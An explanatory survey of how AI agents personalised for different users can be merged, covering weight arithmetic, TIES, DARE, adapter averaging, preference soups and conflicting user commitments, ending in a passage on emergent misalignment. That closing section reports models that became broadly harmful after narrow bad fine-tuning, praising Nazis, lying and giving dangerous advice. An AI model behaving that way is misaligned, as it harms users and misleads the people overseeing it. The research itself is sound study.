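# Merging AI agents that were adapted to different users

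## What is combined when two adapted agents become one

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person, such as answering mail, booking travel or writing code, and operates other software to do so. Many agents adapt to the person they serve. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a personalised agent as one whose choice of action depends on a representation of its user's preferences, as well as on the task and the agent's internal state. Two agents that start out identical can therefore behave quite differently after months with different people. Merging them means making a single agent that replaces both. What happens to each agent's adaptations to its user depends heavily on the merging method.

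Suppose that Ana and Ben own a small firm, and each has an assistant built on the same base model, a general-purpose model that a developer trains once and others adapt. Ana's assistant writes curt emails and avoids spending money. Ben's writes long, friendly emails and books better hotels. Ana has told hers, in confidence, that she may sell her share of the firm, and Ben has told his to delete everything about his divorce. They now decide that one assistant would be cheaper than two.

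No published experiment appears to have fully tested merging agents that were adapted to different users. Studies of merging mostly combine specialists, such as a model tuned for mathematics with one tuned for code, and then score the result on each specialism. These studies explain well how merging works, but they do not measure whether a merged assistant would still treat Ana and Ben as their own assistants did.

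### Weights, memory and instructions

Adaptation can sit in the model's weights, in a memory store or in standing instructions, and "combining" means something different in each place.

The weights are the numbers, typically billions of them, that determine how a model turns input into output. Training a model further on one person's data (fine-tuning) changes these numbers. To save effort, developers often leave the base model frozen and instead train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that modifies the model's behaviour. Adapters can encode facts as well as manners and tastes. In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026), for example, each simulated person has a separate adapter trained on that person's life events. Combining two agents' weights is arithmetic that turns two lists of numbers into one, and the new list has no labels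 showing which agent each part came from.

A memory store keeps records about the user and past sessions outside the weights. Software retrieves the relevant records and places them in the prompt, the text that the model receives. A store usually holds a user's facts, preferences, goals, constraints, relationships and experiences, according to *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026). Combining two stores means putting both sets of records in one place, without averaging them. A record such as "prefers the aisle seat" can stay exactly as it was written. But it doesn't identify who prefers the aisle seat, because Ana's own store had only one user. A store with several users needs owner attribution, which means that each record identifies the user it belongs to.

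Standing instructions are text that a user writes once and that applies to every conversation, as in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. Combining two sets means joining the texts or rewriting them as one. If Ana's instruction is "never more than three sentences" and Ben's is "always explain your reasoning in full", the joined text contradicts itself. Unless someone edits it, the model will resolve the contradiction anew each time, perhaps differently.

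Products don't always keep these categories separate. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists custom instructions among the sources that the memory feature can draw on, along with past chats and saved memories. The difference still matters in practice. *MAPLE* (2026), which proposes an architecture for personalised agents, points out that a user can see, correct or delete an explicit record, whereas information in weights or adapters is much less transparent. Ben, who wants information about his divorce removed, can search a memory store for it but has no comparable way to search an adapter.

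### The arithmetic of a weight merge

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the notion on which much of weight merging now rests. Take the weights of a fine-tuned model and subtract, number by number, the weights of its base model. The difference is the task vector. Ana's task vector is thus everything that training on Ana's data did to the model, and adding it back to the base model restores her version exactly. To merge her model with Ben's, add both vectors to the base, each multiplied by a chosen factor:

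merged weights = θ₀ + a·τ(Ana) + b·τ(Ben)

θ₀ stands for the base model's weights, τ for a task vector, and a and b for Ana's and Ben's mixing weights. When a = b = 0.5, the result is the average of the two models. The mixing weights need not add up to one, and the general form, as in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), allows a separate factor for each vector.

In tests on image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues found that a merge of two specialists kept, on average, 98.9% of each specialist's accuracy on its own task. With eight specialists, the best merge kept 91.2%. They also fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. This result is more relevant to Ana and Ben because it suggests that a task vector can carry a manner of speaking as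 well as a skill.

*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) partly explains why adding two such vectors gives a sensible result. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss, a measure of the model's error. If fine-tuning took only one such step, computed over all the data, the task vector would be that direction times the step size. These directions add, so the sum of Ana's and Ben's vectors would equal the step from training the base model on both people's data at once. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so a linear merge only approximates an assistant trained for both people together, by a procedure that doesn't distinguish between them.

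### Why a common base matters

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually works badly if they were trained separately from scratch, because a network's internal units have no natural order. Consider a tiny network that computes x − y for positive inputs. One unit reads x and passes it on with a factor of +1, while the other reads y and passes it on with a factor of −1. If the two units swap places along with their connections, the network still computes x − y. But if we average the original with the swapped version, each unit reads half of x and half of y, and each outgoing factor is the mean of +1 and −1, which is zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. A layer of n units has n! possible orderings, as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, and nothing makes two separate training runs arrive at the same one.

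Researchers test for this problem by moving in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's and measuring the error along the way. A rise in error midway, called a barrier, means that the average of the two models is worse than either one. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of copies of the same image classifier, giving each copy its data in a different random order after they split. When the copies split at the start of training, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing in all but the smallest network. When they split after 3% of training (for ResNet-20) or 20% (for the larger ResNet-50), there was no barrier.

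*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) found the same for fine-tuning. Two models that started from the same pre-trained weights had no barrier between them, while two that started from random weights did, even when those random weights were identical. This suggests that shared training helps more than a shared starting point alone. Crisostomi attributes the effect partly to pre-training, which fixes the arrangement of the units before fine-tuning begins. On clip-art images, the two models that started from pre-trained weights ended up 178 units apart in weight space, compared with 822 for the two that started from random weights. This distance matters because, under a bound given by Song and Zheng, the possible damage from averaging grows with the square of the distance.

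Ana's and Ben's assistants share a base, so their weights are candidates for merging. If Ben had used a different company's model, most merging methods would not apply. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) points out that these methods assume the same starting weights, architecture and layout, and often the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces for the model). In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa merged some separately trained networks by first reordering the units of one to match the other, but they also found a case where no reordering worked. Memory records and instructions are text, so they move between different models far more easily.

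Sharing a base model doesn't guarantee a successful merge, either. *Model Merging*, a conference tutorial by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone, shows that merged models fall further behind as the number of tasks grows, and Oxford Mathematics acknowledges that it is not always clear when or why a particular merging rule should succeed. *Will it Merge?*, by Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), offers one clue. They took 824 trivia questions that a small Llama model got wrong and trained a separate adapter for each, which fixed 639 of them. Then they merged each successful adapter with random others and checked whether the merged model still gave the corrected answer. Corrections survived more often when the base model had already given the right answer nearly as high a probability as the most likely wrong one.

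If that carries over to personal assistants, Ana's preference for short emails should survive merging better than her accountant's name, because any base model can already write short emails but none could have known the name. This is a guess based on trivia questions, though, and *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) reports that the properties that make a model easy to merge depend heavily on the merging method, and that the same property can help under one method and hurt under another.

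### When the changes pull in opposite directions

A plain average lets opposite changes cancel and dilutes any change that only one model made. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method designed to prevent both. TIES first trims each task vector, keeping only the largest changes (20% of them in the standard recipe) and setting the others to zero. It then elects a sign for each parameter (a single weight) by adding up the surviving changes and taking the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the nonzero changes with the elected sign, multiplies the result by a scaling factor, and adds it to the base model.

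The table shows the effect on three parameters. It lists Ana's and Ben's changes, the linear merge with equal shares, and two versions of TIES with a scaling factor of 1.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's change | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Ben's change | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Linear merge, half each | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| TIES without trimming | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| TIES, keeping each person's largest change | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

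The linear merge nearly cancels both people's changes to parameter 1, and it halves Ana's change to parameter 3, which Ben's training didn't change. Under TIES without trimming, the changes to parameter 1 add up to 0.2, so TIES keeps the positive change and discards Ben's −0.6. At parameter 3, it averages only the nonzero changes, so Ana's 0.6 stays the same. The merged vector is then identical to Ana's, which means Ben would be using Ana's assistant.

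With only two models, the election means that the larger change wins, which is how *SimMerge* (2026) writes the two-model version. The size of a change is a poor measure of how much the user cares about it. It may reflect how long someone trained the model or on how much data, so a person who uses an assistant daily could override one who uses it weekly in parameter after parameter. Trimming can also remove a change on which both users agree. In the last row of the table, the change Ana and Ben shared is gone because it was neither user's largest change.

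Yadav and colleagues justify trimming with a test on eleven tasks, in which models that kept only the top 20% of their changes performed about as well as before. This is good evidence that trimming preserves skills, but weaker evidence that it would preserve a faint preference that shows up in one conversation out of fifty. Even on skills, TIES doesn't always do best. With fixed settings, it scored 74.4 on a large T5 language model, compared with 73.5 for adding the task vectors, 59.6 for plain averaging, and an average of 88.8 for the separate specialists. On a smaller T5, adding the vectors beat TIES by 73.2 to 69.7.

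A preference such as "book the better hotel" is a pattern over a great many parameters in Ben's model, each of which also affects other behaviour. Losing Ben's change to one parameter may therefore weaken several of his preferences slightly, or make no visible difference. The example could be misread as showing that each parameter holds a single preference.

A method called DARE ("drop and rescale") shows how widely the changes are spread. The method, introduced by Yu, Yu and colleagues in *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), deletes a random fraction p of the changes in a task vector and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, a change of 0.8 has a 90% chance of becoming 0 and a 10% chance of becoming 8, so its average is still 0.8. The expected output of a single linear layer therefore stays exactly the same. This proof does not extend to a whole network, which contains nonlinear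 steps, so the evidence for DARE comes from tests. In these, language models tuned for mathematics or code kept their abilities with 90% and sometimes 99% of the changes deleted. Random deletion on that scale would normally destroy an ability that depended on a handful of particular parameters.

DARE only thins the task vectors, and another rule then merges them. In the example, with p = 0.5 and equal shares, if the random draw keeps Ana's changes to parameters 1 and 3 and Ben's to parameter 2, doubling and averaging gives (0.8, 0.5, 0.6), which is Ana's vector. The opposite draw gives Ben's, (−0.6, 0.5, 0). The average over all possible draws is the linear merge, (0.1, 0.5, 0.3), so DARE does not inherently favour the larger change. It does make collisions rare. With p = 0.9, changes from both people survive at the same parameter only 1% of the time. Yu and colleagues find that DARE works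 only when the changes are small. Ordinary fine-tuning moves most weights by less than 0.002, but after further large-scale pre-training the changes can reach about 0.03, and DARE stops working.

### Averaging two adapters

If Ana's and Ben's adaptations are stored in adapters, merging them involves a further choice, which is easy to make by accident. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the common type of adapter, stores the change to a large table of weights as two thin tables, B and A, which are multiplied to produce it. One can average the two products, or average the B's and the A's separately and then multiply, and the two methods give different models.

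A example in which each table is a single number shows why. If Ana's factors are 2 and 1 and Ben's are 1 and 3, their products are 2 and 3, with a mean of 2.5. The averaged factors are 1.5 and 2, and their product is 3. That 3 is a quarter of 2·1 + 1·3 + 2·3 + 1·1. The terms 2·1 and 1·3 are the changes that training produced. The terms 2·3 and 1·1, which make up more than half of the total, pair one person's first factor with the other person's second, and nobody trained those pairs to work together. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) notes that there is no guarantee that one adapter's B fits the output of another adapter's A.

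Averaging the factors can even cancel the adapters out completely. The factors (2, 1) and (−2, −1) both multiply to 2, so they describe the same adapter, but their averages are 0 and 0. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) warns of this kind of cancellation between separately trained adapters. In *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025), merging the factors separately typically lowered performance by more than 10% on average, compared with merging the products. Averaging the factors also shrinks each adapter's own change more than averaging the products does. *Mostly Reading* (2026) calculates that, with N adapters, each one's own change enters the result at 1/N² of its trained size instead of 1/N. For Ana and Ben, that is a quarter each instead of a half.

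Stacking the factors side by side, as in *Open Vision Banana* (2026), gives the exact weighted sum of the changes, but doubles the adapter's size when two people's adapters are merged. *Latent Merger* (2026) includes a variant that compresses the averaged product back to the original size, with some loss. Factor averaging is still used, including for personalisation. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it to merge specialist adapters into models fitted to simulated users, who mostly preferred the result to an equal-share merge, so it evidently doesn't ruin the merged model in every setting. But saying only that Ana's and Ben's adapters were averaged doesn't fully describe how their assistants were combined.

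### Values and commitments

Weight merging combines dispositions. Here, a value means a disposition to prefer some outcomes to others, such as thrift in Ana's assistant and comfort in Ben's. Dispositions come in degrees, so it makes sense to ask for an assistant halfway between the two, though a given merge may not produce one. A commitment is something an agent has undertaken to a particular user, such as a promise, a confidence, a deletion request, or a standing instruction. It has both a content and a principal, the person to whom the agent owes it and on whose behalf the agent acts. A halfway point makes little sense for commitments, since the merged assistant either tells Ben that Ana may sell her share or does not.

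The same behaviour can come from training or from a written instruction. Ana's assistant, for example, may write short emails because it was trained to or because she once told it to. If merging averages that training with the training of Ben's assistant, which writes long emails, both users get medium-length ones. If the merged agent instead keeps the instruction labelled as Ana's, she gets short emails and Ben gets long ones.

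When each assistant had only one user, nobody had to record the user's name. In Ana's assistant, "the user" meant Ana, and "don't tell anyone" meant anyone except Ana. After the merge, "the user" can mean Ana or Ben, so the request no longer shows who made it or who is exempt from it. Ana can later allow the agent to discuss the sale, but Ben can't allow it for her, so the agent needs some way to know that the request was Ana's.

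I think commitments can only partly be explained as values. An agent that keeps promises does so because it is disposed to, and that disposition can be stored in the weights.

The disposition makes the assistant keep confidences, but it does not include the fact that Ana asked for silence about the sale. An assistant with excellent general discretion and no trace of her request may well mention the sale when Ben asks about the firm's future.

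Weights can also hold such facts, as the adapters trained on life events illustrate, so an explicit record is not strictly necessary, but it is safer. A linear merge may weaken a fact in the weights, and TIES may remove part of the pattern that encodes it. Afterwards, the only way to check is to question the model. A record that names Ana, the subject and the people who must not hear about it can survive the merge intact, and Ana can inspect it. The record has an effect only if the model is disposed to act on it, and that disposition depends on the weights.

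Ben's request to delete everything about his divorce is difficult to handle in a merge. Ben told Ana about the divorce and she mentioned it to her own assistant, so combining the two memory stores would restore the information. The merged assistant would have a reason to exclude it only if a record of Ben's request survived, and the simplest way to honour the request is to erase that record too. Ben's assistant would instead have to keep a note that he asked for the subject to be removed, without any details of the divorce.

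## Averaging models trained on different preferences and personalities

A few studies merge models that differ in preferences or personality rather than skills, which is closer to the case of Ana's and Ben's assistants. But these studies nearly always build the merged model for one person, whose preferences determine whether the mixture is right. An assistant that serves both Ana and Ben can't be judged by one person's preferences alone.

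### One model for each preference

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, trained six versions of a seven-billion-parameter chat model, each towards a single preference. The preferences formed three opposed pairs:

- answers that an elementary school student could follow, or answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow
- concise answers, or answers that leave out no background
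- friendly and funny answers, or unfriendly ones

In place of human raters, GPT-4 compared two answers at a time and picked the one that better fitted a single preference. A reward model (a model that scores answers) learned from these picks, and reinforcement learning then trained each version of the chat model to give answers that score highly.

A user who wants simple, thorough and friendly answers gets a weighted average of the three models trained for those preferences, computed on demand. The main attraction is that merging requires less training. The competing method in the paper trains one model on every combination of preferences, and the number of combinations doubles with each new pair of preferences. Merging needs only one new model per new preference. When Jang and colleagues added a sassy and a sarcastic style, the combinations rose from 8 to 16. They had to retrain the competing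 model on all 16, while merging needed two more models. GPT-4 still preferred the merged models in 59% of the comparisons that had a winner.

The main evaluation used 50 open-ended prompts and all eight original combinations. For each pair of answers, the judge chose a winner on each of the three preferences, and the method that won on more of them won the comparison. Against five other methods, the soup won an average of 55.2% of decided comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge and 55.3% with 24 crowdworkers. However, the crowdworkers preferred the jointly trained method to the soup, by 56% to 44%.

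Under this scoring rule, a merged model can win on simplicity and thoroughness, lose on friendliness every time, and still get a perfect score. A single user might accept that, but if friendliness is Ben's preference and the other two are Ana's, Ben gets nothing. The experiment also never merged opposite preferences, because every combination takes one preference from each pair. It doesn't show what an average of the concise and exhaustive versions would write, which is the merge that Ana and Ben need.

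### Inferring the mixing weights from choices

Personalized Soups requires users to state their preferences. Shen and colleagues removed that requirement in 2026 with Bayesian Pairwise Merging, which infers a user's mixing weights from a series of choices between two outputs.

The method starts with a library of experts, one adapter for each scoring criterion, all trained from the same base model. For short stories there are 16 experts, with criteria such as imagery, coherence and length. The user reads pairs of outputs and picks the better one in each pair. Software scores both outputs on every criterion and records the differences in a list, d, scaled so that the largest difference is 1 or −1. The method then assumes that the user has a hidden list of weights, w, which says how much each criterion matters. The weights can't be negative and they add up to one. The chance that the user picks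 output A over output B is

P(A over B) = σ(w·d / τ)

Here w·d is the sum of each difference times its weight. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The last term, τ, describes how erratic the user is, and a large τ pushes every probability towards 50%.

Suppose there are only two criteria, brevity and warmth, and τ = 0.5. Email A is much shorter than email B but somewhat colder, so d = (1, −0.5). If Ana's weights are 0.7 for brevity and 0.3 for warmth, w·d is 0.55 and she picks A 75% of the time. If Ben's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, w·d is −0.2 and he picks A 40% of the time. One choice therefore reveals little about a user's weights, but a hundred choices rule out many possible weights.

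The method starts by giving every criterion the same expected weight. It updates the weights on all the user's choices with Bayes' rule, and each criterion's posterior mean weight becomes the mixing weight of its expert. If imagery has a mean weight of 0.2, the imagery expert makes up a fifth of the merge. If the user has made no choices, all experts have equal shares.

Shen and colleagues tested the method mainly on simulated users, language models following written descriptions, such as one of an emergency doctor who wants the most urgent finding first. The same language model made the choices and later judged the merged models on new inputs. The table shows the percentage of decided comparisons in which these users preferred the merge fitted to their choices over three alternatives.

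| Alternative | Radiology summaries, 100 / 500 choices | Image captions, 100 / 500 choices | Stories, 100 / 500 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform merge | 91.7 / 88.4 | 77.1 / 78.7 | 64.3 / 76.1 |
| Uniform merge with written instructions inferred from the choices | 74.4 / 88.6 | 48.2 / 59.5 | 44.0 / 52.6 |
| Model trained directly on the choices | 37.9 / 57.6 | 7.9 / 16.0 | 36.1 / 49.0 |

The fitted merge beat the uniform merge on every task, even with only ten choices. With 100 choices, however, written instructions worked slightly better than the fitted merge on captions and stories. Direct training usually did better still, and by a wide margin on captions. The main advantage of merging here is that it needs no separate training run for each user.

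Shen and colleagues also picked six pairs of simulated users, and in all six, each user preferred the model fitted to its own choices. One author then played two characters: someone choosing captions for a children's picture book and the editor of a photography magazine. Each character preferred its own model, the picture-book character in 94.7% of decided comparisons and the editor in 96.9%. These results come from only one person following two descriptions, but they suggest that a model that suits one user well can suit another very badly.

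The same author compared each fitted model with the uniform merge. For the picture-book character, 48 of the 100 comparisons ended in a tie. For the editor, only 9 did, and the editor preferred the fitted model in 84 of the rest. The uniform merge, which gives every ingredient model an equal share, was evidently much closer to the picture-book character's taste than to the editor's.

Using the inferred weights directly as mixing weights is also a shortcut, because the weights that describe what a user cares about may not be the ones that produce the best model for that user. On image captions, Shen and colleagues used each user's inferred weights to score the individual experts and some random merges. In 125 of 126 cases, a single expert scored higher than the fitted merge. But the scores are an imperfect guide. On radiology summaries, the simulated users liked the fitted merge far more than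 the highest-scoring candidate.

*Bone Soups* (2025) proposes a different conversion. Each ingredient model is trained on a blend of criteria, and the mixing weights are chosen so that the blends add up to what the user wants. Suppose one model learned from 70% brevity and 30% warmth, and the other from the reverse. A user who wants 60% brevity then needs 75% of the first model and 25% of the second, because 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%. Mixing them 60% to 40% would give only 54% brevity, so even one user's preferences can't always be used directly as mixing weights.

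### Building a user's model from other people's adapters

These soups combine models trained on different criteria. Two other methods combine adapters trained on individual people's data, which is closer to merging Ana's assistant with Ben's.

*MTA* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) aims to serve users who have little data. Its method, Merge-then-Adapt, groups existing users by the content of their histories and trains an adapter for the most active user in each group. For a new user, it merges the adapters of the two most similar "anchor" users, weighting each in proportion to its similarity. If the similarity scores are 0.9 and 0.6, the first adapter gets 60% of the weight and the second gets 40%. The method then freezes the merged adapter and trains a very small one on top of it with the new user's data.

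Li and colleagues tested this on LaMP, a benchmark of personal tasks such as predicting how a particular person would tag a film. For film tags, the merge alone was right 36.1% of the time and the small adapter alone 29.2%, while the two together reached 44.4%. For news headlines, the merge alone scored 0.237 for word overlap with the author's actual headlines, and the extra training only raised this to 0.240. Other people's adapters evidently contain much that is useful to a new user.

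But the anchors are useful because they resemble the newcomer, so they probably resemble each other too. When Li and colleagues merged more than two anchors to write scholarly titles, the results got worse, which they attribute to noise from less relevant people. For predicting product ratings, three anchors worked best. Ana and Ben share an assistant because they are at the same firm, and they may not be similar. The experiment also didn't check whether the merged model, which was built for a third person, would still suit either of the anchor users.

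Kim, Shin and Kim (2025), in *Personalized Language Models via Privacy-Preserving Evolutionary Model Merging*, did measure what remains of the people whose adapters go into the merge, although they wanted as little as possible to remain. Their method, PriME, takes adapters that users have agreed to share and searches for the mixing weights that best suit a new user. It tries some weights, scores the merged model, and adjusts them. The score is the fit to the new user minus a penalty for answering as the sharers' own models would:

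score = fit to the new user − α × average agreement with the sharers

With no penalty (α = 0), the merged model chose the same film tag as the most similar sharer's model 58.5% of the time. With α = 5, this fell to 52.0%, and accuracy for the new user fell by about 3%. For one user whose predictions the paper lists, matches dropped from six out of eight to one.

With the minus sign changed to a plus, the same formula could be used to search for a merge that keeps the sharers' behaviour, which is what Ana and Ben want. But agreement alone wouldn't show retention, since two models can both tag an obvious comedy "comedy", so it would have to be compared with how often the base model agrees with the sharer. The questions would also have to come from Ana's and Ben's own use, whereas Kim and colleagues used the new user's questions because they were trying to please that user.

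### Merging personality traits

In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) tried to merge personality traits, which are broader than preferences about writing style or film tags. They used the Big Five, a standard description of personality by five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For the high and low end of each trait, they trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 dialogues and took its task vector, which gave them ten "personality vectors". Adding a vector at a scale below 1 makes the trait weaker than in the trained copy, and a scale above 1 makes it stronger.

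To measure the effect, Sun and colleagues asked each model the 44 items of a personality questionnaire as interview questions, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. On a sample of 400 answers, its ratings correlated at 0.92 with human ratings. When they used a single vector, its scale and the measured trait correlated above 0.9. They could set agreeableness anywhere from 1.1 to 4.9. At a scale of 1, the model with low agreeableness wrote that it was only interested in people who could help it achieve its goal, and at a scale of 2 it wrote "you're just a pawn in my game".

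This is encouraging for merging dispositions. It suggests that arithmetic on the weights can strengthen or weaken a trait quite smoothly, so an intermediate personality is at least possible when only one vector is involved.

Control was much weaker when Sun and colleagues merged five vectors, one for each trait. They built all 32 combinations of high and low ends at four scales, and the average correlation between scale and measured trait fell to about 0.58. For neuroticism it was only 0.42. Thinning out the vectors with DARE before merging raised the average to 0.65, while TIES made almost no difference. In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, TIES reduced the average from 0.55 to 0.31.

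Part of the fall may be statistical, because a correlation tends to shrink when the range of one variable does. The single vectors were scaled up to 2, but the five merged vectors only up to 0.4 each. A prompt that described the desired personality with five adjectives per trait also did better than merging, reaching 0.83 on the same five-trait task. This advantage disappeared when Sun and colleagues looked at word use in the models' self-introductions, where the prompt reached 0.29 and the DARE merge 0.30.

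They attribute the fall to overlap between the vectors, which they measured by cosine similarity. This is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. It was above 0.3 across the ten vectors. All ten come from training a model to chat like a person with a particular personality, so each presumably contains a part common to all ten and a part specific to its trait.

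This is a problem because adding five vectors at a scale of 0.4 gives the part they share 5 × 0.4 = 2 times its trained size, while each trait's own part gets only 0.4 of its size. Sun and colleagues also found that the merged models became worse at following instructions once the five scales added up to more than 2, which fits this calculation. An equal-share average of Ana's and Ben's assistants would keep whatever their training had in common at full size, since the shares add up to one, but would halve what was specific to each.

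The experiments also give some reason to doubt that opposite personalities would cancel out when averaged. Subtracting the vector for high extraversion lowered the extraversion score from 2.80 to 1.35, as expected. Subtracting the vector for low extraversion should have raised the score, but it lowered it slightly, to 2.75. Subtracting the low vector also lowered the score for each of the other four traits, so the high and low vectors are not exact opposites. No merge in the study included both ends of the same trait, so it is hard to predict how a merge of a reserved assistant and an outgoing one would behave.

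### Conflicts between values

Values that sound compatible can also interfere with each other. In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained separate adapters for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They also calculated, for each value, the direction in which a small change to the base model's weights would improve it most. The four directions were broadly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.51, yet their signs disagreed at about 71% of the parameters Kim and Lee examined.

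With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, a uniform merge of the four adapters raised the average score on five benchmarks from 41.2 to 46.4. But the score on a test of exact instruction-following fell from 39.7 to 34.9, even though one of the adapters had been trained for that purpose. If Ben had valued instruction-following and Ana had valued what the other three adapters were trained for, the merge would have served Ben worse despite the higher average.

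Kim and Lee propose a merging rule that modifies TIES by giving a change more weight if it points in the direction that improves its own value. With two users, this doesn't correct the way TIES favours the larger change, because the rule elects signs just as TIES does and uses the preference directions only to break exact ties. If Ana's and Ben's changes have opposite signs, only one remains, and the weighted average of a single change is that change, whatever its weight. The preference information therefore affects the merge almost only where Ana and Ben already agree on the sign.

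Kim and Lee trained the merged model further on preference data, and their controls show that this ordinary training, rather than the merging rule, accounted for most of the recovery after the merge. Ana and Ben could do the same, but they would first have to decide what share of the data should come from each of them.

### The mixing weight as a choice between users

The methods that personalise get their mixing weights from the person they serve. Jang and colleagues have users state their preferences, Shen and colleagues infer them from choices, Li and colleagues use similarity to the new user, and Kim and colleagues search for the weights that best fit that user's records. When there are two users, the mixing weight determines how much each person counts, so it is no longer a fact to discover about one person.

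This decision can easily be made by accident. Suppose Ana gives Bayesian Pairwise Merging 400 choices and Ben gives it 100. The method treats all 500 as one person's choices and gives each the same influence, so the inferred weights will usually end up much closer to Ana's, even though nobody decided that her taste should count four times as much as Ben's. They could instead infer weights for each user separately and average the two sets. But giving them equal shares is also a decision, and a firm where Ana does most of the emailing might reasonably choose otherwise.

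One of Shen and colleagues' experiments comes close to showing the trade-off between two users. They defined a literary reader, who cares about elegant prose, imagery and restraint, and a genre reader, who cares about engagement, surprise, dialogue and coherence. They generated choices from seven mixtures of the two, from fully literary to fully genre, and fitted a merge to each. As the mixture moved towards the genre reader, the merged model did worse against the uniform merge when the literary reader judged and, overall, better when the genre reader judged. This happened even though a story could in principle have pleased both readers, since they had no criterion in common.

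How bad averaging is depends on the preference. Suppose Ana likes 40-word replies and Ben likes 200-word replies, and that length responds smoothly to the mixing weight, so that equal shares give 120-word replies. If annoyance grows with the square of the distance from the ideal, a 120-word reply causes each of them 80² = 6,400 units of annoyance, or 12,800 in total. A 40-word reply causes Ana none and Ben 160² = 25,600. The compromise halves the total, and both can tolerate it because small deviations hardly bother them.

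If annoyance is proportional to the distance from each user's preferred length, the total is 160 for every length between 40 and 200 words, and the mixing weight only changes how it is split between Ana and Ben. If Ana stops reading after 80 words and Ben finds anything under 150 useless, the 120-word reply suits neither. A midpoint is a good compromise only when missing a preference by half the distance is much less than half as bad as missing it by the full distance.

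Ana wants her mother told whenever her travel plans go wrong. Ben is estranged from his father and wants the assistant never to contact him. Suppose each assistant has learned its user's preference as a disposition, so that when travel plans go wrong, Ana's contacts the user's parent 98% of the time and Ben's does so 2% of the time. We can roughly model the merge by averaging the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are about 4 for Ana's assistant and −4 for Ben's.

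No mixing weight gives both Ana and Ben what they want. With equal shares, the average is 0, a probability of 50%, so the merged assistant calls Ben's father half the time and leaves Ana's mother uninformed half the time. With a 75% share for Ana, the average is 2 and the probability rises to 88%. The assistant then still leaves Ana's mother uninformed in about one case out of eight, and it calls Ben's father in the other seven. If the assistant always takes the most probable action, any share above 50% for Ana makes it call Ben's father every time.

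Yet Ana and Ben don't disagree. Ana's mother should get a call and Ben's father should not, and an assistant that could identify its user could easily follow both preferences. The conflict arises because the averaged model has only one disposition about "the user's parent".

*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) describes a way to train a single model without forcing such a midpoint. Each training example pairs one situation with two opposite preferences, p⁺ and p⁻, and gives the right response to each, y⁺ and y⁻. The training minimises

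λ₊ · error(y⁺ given x and p⁺) + λ₋ · error(y⁻ given x and p⁻)

where x is the situation. The factors λ₊ and λ₋ look like mixing weights, but they work differently. Because the model sees which preference applies, it can learn both responses, and reducing one error need not increase the other. A merged assistant trained like this could call Ana's mother and leave Ben's father alone, as long as something in its input told it whose preference to follow.

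This requires new training on examples from both users, so it gives up the savings in compute that make merging attractive. It also can't settle cases in which Ana and Ben have to share one outcome. For example, a letter from the firm to a client can have only one length, so someone still has to decide whose preference counts for more.

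## Merging a misaligned model with another model

The merges of preferences and personalities combined traits that somebody had trained on purpose, but fine-tuning can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. If Ben trains his assistant on years of warm, generous emails, it may also spend the firm's money more freely, even though no email mentioned spending. Ana and Ben are unlikely to check whether a merge keeps this side effect, because they may not know it exists.

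In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) measured what merging does to such side effects. They chose one that is easy to notice, in which models that learned to give bad advice in one field became harmful in general.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that a model develops after training on narrow bad data containing no examples of that behaviour. In the original experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code when users asked for programming help. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that this training also led the model to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

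*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect from wrong answers in eight fields besides code, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition. Fine-tuning must cause the bad behaviour, both the question and the harmful content must lie outside the field of training, and the model must not simply have become less competent. A model that is trained on bad medical advice and then gives more of it therefore doesn't count.

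### Four adapters and a measure of what remains

Zhou and Rodolà used four published adapters, two for Qwen2.5-14B and two for Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, one adapter had learned to give bad medical advice and the other to give risky financial advice. Every adapter has a narrow harmful behaviour, which it learned directly from its training data, and a broad one, which emerged without being taught directly.

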